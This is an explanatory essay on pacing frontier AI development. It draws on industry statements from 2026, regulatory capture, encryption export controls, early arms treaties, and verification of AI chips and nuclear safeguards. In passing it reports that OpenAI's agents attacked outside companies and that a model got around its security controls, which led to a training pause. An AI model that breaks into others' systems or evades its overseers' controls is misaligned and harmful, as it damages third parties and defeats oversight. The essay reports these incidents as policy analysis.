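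According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem: the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, and a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind. Anthropic was declining to be that developer, which corresponds to the company that gets nothing in the table.

People disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change that its author presents as a personal view, points out that earlier versions let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. One commenter on the post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, quoted an earlier description of such policies, which promised to delay development "if needed". The commenter thought it would be odd to read an unstated exception into those words for when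 competitors kept going. If the defence is right, the pledge was conditional from the start, and outsiders had less reason to rely on it than many believed.

Five months later, employees asked for the means to impose a limit on everyone. On 28 July, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists, wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

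They were asking for the ability to slow down if it became necessary, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down. In its endorsement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The employees' letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies see the dilemma, but weak evidence of how much their employers would give up to escape it.

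On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies that summer. He blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom". Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but Amodei left limits on the rate of progress to agreements, first among developers in democratic countries and then between governments. He said some of the agreements among developers would need government support.

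Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" but did not back any particular policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta cited his company's own delay of Muse AI and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

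A company's place in the race does not fully explain the split. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of the rest, and a company that is behind could fear that a common limit would keep it there. But by the same account xAI was also behind, and Musk sided with Amodei.

Amodei's position also reflects the threat of a competitor outside the agreement. He insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed tighter restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. American companies can accept a limit more easily if foreign companies cannot exploit it.

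OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules three days before Amodei's essay. Lehane asked Congress for testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, and for agreed standards on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, and Lehane acknowledged that it had previously declined to support some of the bills it now backed. He attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. The change was smaller than it looks, since OpenAI had also sought national standards in its 2025 letter. But its main aim then was to prevent conflicting state laws, whereas by September 2026 it was encouraging states to keep legislating until Congress acted.

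Both leading companies also slowed down alone, so their behavior did not exactly match the payoff table. OpenAI paused training in September after a model got around its security controls. Anthropic delayed training for six weeks, though not in response to any incident, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A short pause may harm a company less than the table implies, and a company has its own reasons to avoid building a model that breaks into other people's computers.

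Still, as one would expect, Anthropic plans a shorter wait when acting alone than it wants for everyone. Lotz reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggested that legislation set a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

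### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that large companies ask for rules to keep out competitors. This would be regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion column, argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than newcomers can. When OpenAI asked California in August to add requirements to the state's AI safety law, Fortune (2026) cited an expert who thought the company might have motives besides preventing a catastrophe. China's Global Times, as Alberto quotes it, accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

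The usual reply is that lawmakers can limit the duties to the largest developers. Lehane proposes applying them to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and exempting startups. He also warns against using safety rules to restrict open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. His warning counts against a simple version of the charge, because cheap open models are among the competitors that OpenAI would most like to eliminate. Lawfare notes that Amodei, too, has repeatedly called for fewer hurdles for smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

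Exempting small firms spares them the cost of compliance, but a company that grows large enough to challenge the leaders will lose the exemption and face standards the leaders helped to write. Any threshold based on compute will also have to fall as algorithms improve, so the rules will cover smaller firms. A limit on the pace of progress could preserve the current ranking of companies even if every company obeyed it.

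Amodei's position on liability is better evidence of sincerity than his support for testing, because keeping companies exposed to lawsuits costs Anthropic money and does little to keep competitors out. But a company risks little by supporting a bill that Congress hasn't passed. A rule can also be good even if it benefits the company that supports it. A legislator can accept that OpenAI would profit from mandatory testing and still want the tests, as long as someone other than OpenAI decides what counts as passing.

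### The encryption controls of the 1990s

In the 1990s, American software companies fought their government's limits on exporting encryption, and largely won. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. For decades the main users were armed forces, diplomats and, later, banks. The US government put encryption on the Munitions List, its register of military goods, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the licences and had an interest in keeping foreigners' encryption weak.

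Americans could use whatever encryption they liked within the United States. In 1992 software companies won a faster export procedure, but only for certain products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

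The Clinton administration wanted people to have strong encryption that the police could still unlock. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls using a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Buying the chip was voluntary, though the government hoped to create a market with its own orders.

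Companies doubted that foreigners would buy Clipper telephones, which the U.S. government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the data field that police used to identify a chip's key. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the field, so a user could forge the field by trying about 65,000 values and keep the encryption while blocking the wiretap. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the telephones, and the project faded away.

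Software and hardware companies lobbied Congress against export controls on encryption, arguing that they handed sales to foreign competitors. More than half the members of the House of Representatives eventually sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The FBI, by contrast, sought guaranteed access to encrypted messages, even inside the United States. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and recommended looser controls.

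President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list later that year. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed how little protection 56-bit keys gave by building a machine for under $250,000 that found one in less than three days.

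Opponents also went to court. The State Department had let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book containing encryption programs but not a disk with the same text, and a federal judge in Washington ruled against him in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish it. A judge in San Francisco held that source code is speech protected by the Constitution. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The litigation put pressure on the controls, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing, so the courts did not settle whether they were lawful.

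The new rules took effect in January 2000. After a single technical review, companies could sell mass-market encryption products with keys of any length almost anywhere except the seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. Programmers could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. Some licensing and reporting duties remained.

Export controls on encryption lasted for decades while it had few civilian buyers. They came under serious attack once companies wanted to sell software for shopping and banking on the web, so commercial value explains much of the timing. But commercial value alone is not enough to end export controls, since the United States still restricts exports of AI chips, which earn their makers enormous sums.

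Anyone can copy a program, whereas making a chip takes a factory. The American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, for free in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Customs officials investigated him for about three years before prosecutors dropped the case. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The export controls were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from determined foreign buyers.

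Yet PGP was abroad almost nine years before the government gave way, so copying alone doesn't explain the decision either. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and the controls kept much of that encryption weak for years. Probably, copying reduced what the controls could achieve, while commercial value gave powerful companies a reason to end them. A finished AI model is as easy to copy as PGP was, but the chips needed to train it are not. Having encryption controls in place decades before the commercial market existed also wasn't enough to preserve them.

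## The case for building early, and the objections to it

The fate of the encryption controls is a warning to anyone who wants to act early on AI. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Resistance to a limit grows as the technology becomes more strategically valuable.
2. The tools for checking a limit take years to develop.
3. People can build those tools, and the institutions to use them, before the parties agree on a limit.
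4. What people build early survives once the stakes rise.

Governments could safely wait if resistance to limits did not grow or if verification tools took only weeks to build. An early start would be wasted if its results failed under pressure.

"Building early" can mean adopting a limit, such as a promise not to train models above a certain number of FLOP. It can also mean building the capacity to check such a promise, such as tested equipment or trained inspectors, without yet promising anything. The four premises are more plausible for capacities than for limits.

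### Three early limits

In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague adopted a declaration against dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. Balloons made poor bombers because their crews could hardly steer or aim. The delegates first favoured a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army officer, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that better aircraft might strike accurately enough to shorten a war.

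By the time a second conference considered renewing the declaration in 1907, France and Germany were flying powered airships. Britain and the United States accepted the renewal, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not. An Italian pilot dropped bombs in Libya in 1911. The declaration covered only wars in which every belligerent had accepted it, so it did not apply to the First World War.

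The balloon ban is good evidence that governments resist limits on a technology more as it becomes more valuable. Several that had accepted a ban in 1899 refused almost the same text eight years later, once aircraft looked useful. The ban is also evidence against the idea that early limits survive, though it had an expiry date and no means of verification or enforcement.

The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states signed in 1959, has lasted much better. It forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent, and lets the original parties send observers to any station at any time. The Soviet Union accepted those observers although it resisted foreign inspectors at home. Coe and Vaynman's account of the transparency-security trade-off would predict this, because a research station in Antarctica held few secrets that could help an enemy.

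The parties also gave up very little under the treaty. Seven of the twelve claimed territory in Antarctica, and the treaty froze those claims without requiring anyone to abandon them. Mining was the most likely source of trouble. In 1988 the parties negotiated a convention that would have allowed regulated mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the parties agreed to a ban instead. They tightened the limits as interest in Antarctic minerals grew, which supports acting early. But nobody had found a deposit worth the expense of extracting it, so the temptation to mine was never very strong.

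The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. It does not ban spy satellites, which both superpowers had come to depend on, or nuclear missiles that only pass through space. Those missiles were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control than bombs in orbit, so the superpowers gave up a weapon for which they already had a better substitute. The Soviet Union still tested and deployed a system that could send a warhead partway around the Earth. The United States chose not to call this a violation because the warhead did not complete an orbit.

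The ban may now be under more strain. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied it and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban. If the Americans are right, Russia has found a use for an orbital weapon that a missile can't serve as easily, and the treaty is being seriously tested for the first time.

The two treaties that survived were early and required states to give up little. The balloon ban was also early, but keeping it came to require a larger sacrifice. The size of the sacrifice therefore seems to explain survival better than timing does, though the two may not be entirely separate. Because nobody built military bases in Antarctica, no garrison or contractor had a stake in keeping them open. An early limit can keep the sacrifice small by preventing such interests from forming, but three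 cases are too few to show how much this effect contributed to the treaties' survival.

At least one early limit on AI resembles the early limits that lasted. In 2024, the United States and China agreed on the need to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Neither government seems to want a machine making that decision, so the promise requires them to give up little and may well last. A cap on training runs, by contrast, would take away something both governments want.

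Resistance to limits doesn't always grow with a technology's value. The naval powers limited battleships when those ships were at the height of their prestige. And a state that is behind may resist most strongly at the beginning. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China may see proposals for an AI deal as a covert way to contain its rise. He says China appears to be racing for parity in nuclear weapons instead of negotiating from behind, and he considers this the closer parallel to AI. If he is right, China might be more willing to accept limits after it catches up. The United States would then probably be less willing, because it would have lost the lead that a limit could have preserved.

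### How long the tools take

Scher and Thiergart base their claim that verification methods need years of work on estimates for particular tools, which they published in November 2024 and describe as rough. More recently, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) identified checks that the US government could introduce in about a year. These would establish where exported chips are, who is using them and whether that use is prohibited. The checks are meant for American export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think they could also help monitor a future international agreement.

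Whether these development times are long depends on how fast AI is changing. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported in 2026 that this length doubles roughly every seven months for software engineering. The last column of the table extends that trend over each tool's development time.

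| Tool | Estimated time to develop | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | None | None |
| Checks on exported chips | About 1 year | About 3 times |
| Software that recognises a chip's activity from measurements such as power use | Under 2 years | Up to 11 times |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1–3 years | 3 to 35 times |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production | At least 11 times |
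| New chips with stronger security, in wide use | 2–5 years | 11 to 380 times |

Seven months is a cautious estimate of how long the length of tasks AI can complete takes to double. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would mean a 17-fold increase in a single year. Neither trend can be relied on for five years, and longer tasks don't translate directly into strategic value. Comparing dates is more robust. IFP cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that point to fully automated AI research by 2028. If development of new secure chips began in late 2026, they would be in wide use between late 2028 and late 2031.

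The estimates may also reflect neglect as much as difficulty. IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI. More money and staff would presumably speed up work on the software and prototypes, but they would do less to shorten the time it takes to manufacture a new generation of chips and replace the old ones.

Inspectors could count chips tomorrow if governments let them in, and Scher and Thiergart stress that more access can often substitute for missing technology. Developing ways to check without exposing secrets takes years. IFP expects that a reliable international agreement reached today would need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, and that without better tools, "pacing" AI development could mean pausing it. Better tools would therefore widen the range of possible bargains, much as reducing the harm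 from exposure did in the earlier calculation with invented numbers.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, acknowledges that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes could hold up verification before technical limits do. These disputes also take time to settle, which strengthens the case for starting early, but technical research can't settle them.

### Seismologists and the test ban

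Seismologists developed a monitoring system for a nuclear test ban long before governments agreed to one. Underground tests were the hardest to monitor because distant instruments record shaking from both explosions and earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slip past each other. Explosions therefore tend to produce weaker waves along the Earth's surface relative to the waves that travel through its interior. Analysts compare these two types of wave, and use arrival times at several stations to work out where the shaking began.

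Experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva in July 1958 to discuss a system for detecting nuclear tests. Console's *The GSE Story* describes a British proposal for 160 to 170 land-based control posts, each with about ten seismic sensors. Governments didn't build that network, and in 1963 they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Detection kept improving, and by the late 1960s it had reached the standard that negotiators had wanted in 1963. Even so, governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the 30 years after the treaty.

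In 1976, while the nuclear powers were still testing, the Group of Scientific Experts began designing a system through which countries could share seismic data. Its parent organisation was the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. The Group had held 44 formal sessions by May 1996, according to the Conference's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-quatrième session* (1996).

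The Group ran three international trials, each more demanding than the last. In 1984 participants exchanged basic measurements over the network used by weather services, and practised sending them to the kind of international data centre that a treaty would need. In 1987 the Group agreed on a second trial that would add recordings of the seismic waves, so that analysts elsewhere could examine the evidence instead of relying on another country's summary. The Conference on Disarmament recorded that experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan all gave the Group results from their national research. *GSETT 3* explains that the third trial was meant to collect, distribute and process data rapidly under realistic conditions. The trial reached full scale on 1 January 1995.

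Governments had by then begun negotiating a comprehensive ban. Under their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, negotiators were to take the Group's work into account. The negotiations finished in 1996, but the treaty has never entered into force. Ringdal (1996) observed that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four technologies in the planned system, and gave the Group much of the credit. The other three would detect radioactive material, sound waves in the air and sound waves in the oceans.

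This history supports the claim that rivals can build a verification system before they agree on a limit. But such work can achieve little by itself, because adequate detection existed for more than two decades before the political conditions for a treaty did. Negotiators included three less developed technologies in their plans, so years of joint trials evidently weren't essential for every component. The Group's work probably made the treaty quicker to negotiate and its monitoring more credible, but there is no reason to think it ended the arms race.

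Limits on AI are harder to verify than a nuclear test ban in several ways. Seismologists could work from thousands of kilometres away, while many proposed AI checks need access to a data centre or the chips inside it. Seismic findings from 1976 were still useful in 1995 because underground explosions shook the ground in the same way, but AI developers keep changing how they train models. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that the Group worked inside an established arms-control system, and that developing verification for AI can't take two decades. He recommends short cycles of testing and revision, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

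### What researchers want to build before an agreement

When asked whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes his answer as an example of the problem verification is supposed to solve. A reliable way to check whether China had paused wouldn't commit Vance to a pause, but it would remove one of his reasons against it.

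IFP wants an AI Verification Consortium to develop verification methods. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI models, would lead it together with industry. The consortium would decide which facts about computing need checking and by when, pay technical teams, and give them hardware. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. The consortium would eventually coordinate construction of a complete data centre whose work outsiders could verify.

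The most original proposal is a contest in cheating and detecting it. Each team would receive a small cluster of AI chips, drawing less than a megawatt, and run ordinary AI work on it. The teams would install their own verification equipment and sign mock agreements about how they may use their chips. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught and to teams that proved another team had broken one. The contest would provide evidence that is now scarce, because most of the success in recognising what chips are doing comes from studies in which nobody was trying to hide it.

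IFP also recommends that the US defence research agency, DARPA, run its own programme. It cites Project Vela, through which DARPA's predecessor developed ways to detect nuclear tests. Vela began in 1959, four years before the treaty it helped to monitor.

Its proposal for China is more modest. The two governments would use their new AI dialogue to draft guidelines for managing sudden jumps in capability. They would also discuss which verification tools they might use and whether each side or a third party should do the checking. IFP explicitly does not recommend that anyone commit to following the guidelines. It compares the value of the exercise to that of planning for the day after a crisis.

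Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) go further towards joint work in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western authors that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They want researchers to turn broad goals for governing AI into concrete, checkable claims, and they discuss methods based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. They note that the methods differ in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more testing and the involvement of public authorities and companies.

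A Chinese inspector has little reason to trust a sealed device designed in the United States, however well it performs, which gives joint research an advantage over purely American research. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent for this kind of cooperation in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites (cited in Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

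IFP's plan recommends both verification and tighter export controls, and the two are in tension. The controls could raise the American advantage in compute over China from about 10 times to well over 100 times. IFP argues that a larger lead would give the United States more time and more leverage in negotiations. But that lead might also make the United States less willing to accept a limit, and confirm China's suspicion that talk of safety is a way to hold China back.

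### Whether a capacity survives

A capacity can decay or go unused just as a limit can. Kimmel recalls that the United States and China had a crisis telephone line between their defence ministries. When the American defence secretary tried to use it after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the Chinese military didn't connect the call. China had also suspended several dialogues the year before, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. A joint laboratory or an inspection office could likewise be suspended or ignored in the next dispute.

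Verification capacities are more likely to last if people also want them for another reason. Seismic stations record earthquakes, so scientists use their data whether or not a test ban is in force. Verification tools for AI could also have other uses, which would give people a reason to maintain them whatever the state of relations between the US and China. IFP suggests that chips able to report their location would deter smuggling, which could make the US government more comfortable about exporting to friendly countries. American companies could use other tools to prove to one another that they weren't training models on dangerous biological data, without revealing the rest of their training data.

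### Acting before anyone knows enough

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the main objection to early control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could easily change its course but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so entrenched that changing course is slow and expensive. This problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, weakens the case for early limits as much as it supports it. Crozier had a similar worry in 1899, when he refused to permanently give up an aircraft that nobody had yet built.

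Collingridge recommended making choices that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, rather than waiting. Building a capacity fits that advice much better than adopting a limit. If the consortium's prototypes prove useless, the loss is perhaps tens of millions of dollars, on the order of a thousandth of what Anthropic raised on one day in November. A treaty with the wrong limit could last for decades, because every party would have to agree to change it.

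The most likely mistake is choosing a measure that goes out of date. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, and IFP thinks the factor may now be at least ten. The hypothetical model from earlier needed 40,000 chips for 87 days. After three years of threefold annual improvements, about 1,500 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, and with tenfold improvements, 40 chips could. A treaty that still applied only to the original amount of compute would not cover either training run.

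Lowering the threshold over time would help for a while, but not if the danger came from something other than large training runs. Daley points out that developers can also add new capabilities by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. He still thinks monitoring training compute is defensible in the near term. The threshold also matters less if the purpose of a rule is to monitor whichever models are most capable at the time, because developers with the most compute benefit from better algorithms too and are likely to stay ahead.

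Building capacities can also lead to this mistake. A device that counts chip-hours works under any threshold, but someone who has spent five years putting it into every new chip will be reluctant to conclude that chip-hours were the wrong thing to count. It therefore makes sense to develop several kinds of tool at once, and to delay the expensive step of installing one everywhere until trials have shown what it can do.

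### Tools that governments could abuse

A government could use a system built for inspecting data centres to monitor its critics or its companies' competitors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that others could misuse verification mechanisms, and that publishing research on them could help people evade them. One of IFP's five tests for a good policy is whether it avoids a regulatory apparatus "likely to be misused", such as one that concentrates power in a few companies.

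Yet IFP itself recommends that the US government keep a registry of AI chips, which would support both verification and intelligence gathering. Chinese officials could reasonably see such a registry as a tool for spying. Daley warns that even harmless-looking records, such as when chips are available and how often they fail, could reveal a laboratory's schedule or a country's weak points, especially once better AI systems can analyse the stored data. Better monitoring could therefore make agreement harder by frightening the side being inspected.

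He proposes separating evidence of compliance from other information and letting the inspected side check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He reports that researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. The danger is a reason to settle the design early. Engineers can leave a surveillance function out of a device before production, but a government that already has the function will be reluctant to give it up.

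### A false sense of safety

Verification can also reassure people more than it should. An inspector may correctly confirm that a company stayed below a threshold that is no longer a good measure of danger. Or the inspector may find a violation too late. Daley notes that a check that reveals a forbidden training run only after someone has finished and copied the model provides information but no warning. *How to Catch a GPU* covers detection but leaves open what should happen afterward.

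A good test programme can reduce the first kind of overconfidence. The cheating contest would show how often each method fails, so governments could refuse to rely on the weak ones. But the programme can't create a penalty or make anyone willing to impose it.

Research can also become an excuse for delay. A government that doesn't want a limit can always say that the tools need more work, and governments kept testing nuclear weapons for more than two decades after seismologists had met the standard of 1963. IFP's proposed consortium would set deadlines for its tools. The deadlines would be more useful if governments also agreed in advance on how well a tool has to perform, since it would then be harder to raise the standard each time the engineers met it.

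## What nuclear arms control shows

The test ban was one of several attempts to limit nuclear technology. The first came in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, and very few of them. Later ones came when the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands between them. The value of the weapons and the means of checking on them changed between attempts, so comparing the attempts gives some idea of how much an early start helps.

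### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, less than six months after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations set up a commission to propose ways to keep atomic energy peaceful. The US State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, what the United States should offer. Historians call their report the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work, and David Lilienthal, who led the consultants.

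The consultants doubted that inspectors could enforce a simple promise not to build bombs. If states could lawfully mine uranium and run large reactors, inspectors would have to judge whether each owner secretly meant to make weapons. Their alternative, described in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, was an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would also run the mines, the refineries and the plants that could produce bomb material. States and companies could still do research and, in time, operate power stations with fuel leased from the Authority.

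Anyone else's uranium mine or separation plant would then be illegal, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would only have to find it, and the consultants thought nobody could hide the whole effort from mine to bomb. Their problem was distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell a forbidden use of a technology from a permitted one. Their plan solved it by forbidding states and companies almost every activity whose purpose could be in doubt. This would have sacrificed little in 1946, because uranium had few commercial uses.

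Part of the design depended on the Authority "denaturing" its fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it. The consultants expected this to work, but it is not technically possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Anyone who designs controls while a technology is young risks making a similar mistake.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal to the commission in June. He kept most of the consultants' plan but insisted that violators be punished swiftly and that no member of the UN Security Council be able to veto the punishment. He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for long debates.

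The two governments also disagreed about who should take the first risk. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once a system of control was working. Five days later, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations. Measures to ensure compliance would come afterwards.

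Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have abandoned the process early and lost little. The consultants had made much the same point in their chapter on the transition, which Atomic Archive also reproduces. They wrote that the existing plants would remain on American soil throughout, so a breakdown would leave the United States well placed. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have given up its monopoly within three months, with no way of knowing whether anyone else was building a bomb.

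Moscow made some concessions on inspection. In July Gromyko told a closed meeting that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. By October a Soviet scientific adviser was warning his government that it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a proposal for inspection bodies within the Security Council system. This conceded little, since the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council.

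Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. The American government regarded the bomb as its counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. When the commission voted at the end of December, ten members supported Baruch's proposals and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union would use its veto in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

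Better inspection methods would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, because Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make it fail. The plan's history also shows that a technology can be strategically valuable while it is still new. The atomic bomb was less than a year old when Baruch spoke, but it had already destroyed two cities, and the United States had it while the Soviet Union wanted it.

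In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks before anyone had a weapon. They refused. Soviet spies had already reported on the project, so telling the Soviets would have revealed less than the two leaders feared, but no one can know whether it would have changed Stalin's mind.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

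In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Much of the credit usually goes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It let the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, and they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. All the others gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the United Nations had helped to create in 1957. They were also promised help with civilian nuclear technology.

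The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence from nuclear arms control for acting early, because states without the bomb accepted a strict, verified limit while states that had it accepted almost none. But Carl Robichaud, a longtime funder of nuclear security work, argues in Asterisk that other pressures deserve much of the credit for keeping states non-nuclear. The superpowers protected allies that did not build the bomb, exporters restricted sales of sensitive equipment, and states that cheated risked sanctions or air strikes. Over time, most governments also came to see the bomb as something a respectable country did without. South Africa dismantled six finished weapons, which shows that even a state that has built the bomb may give it up when its circumstances change.

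The IAEA's system of checks, which it calls safeguards, begins with a declaration. The state describes each nuclear plant and lists the material in it. The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and periodically measures everything on the premises. Inspectors compare the measured stock with what the accounts say should be there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

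Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the operator finds only 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for, and inspectors have to decide whether someone took it or the measurements were slightly wrong. They count and weigh items themselves, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, seals on containers show whether anyone has opened them, and cameras record what moves.

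The IAEA judges how much missing nuclear material matters using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* stresses that these amounts allow for manufacturing losses, so they are larger than the minimum needed for a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. The IAEA also sets goals for how soon it should detect a diversion.

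| Material | Significant quantity | Detect within |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, fresh | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The deadlines are based on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency assumes the state has already built and tested everything else a bomb requires. The agency may accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

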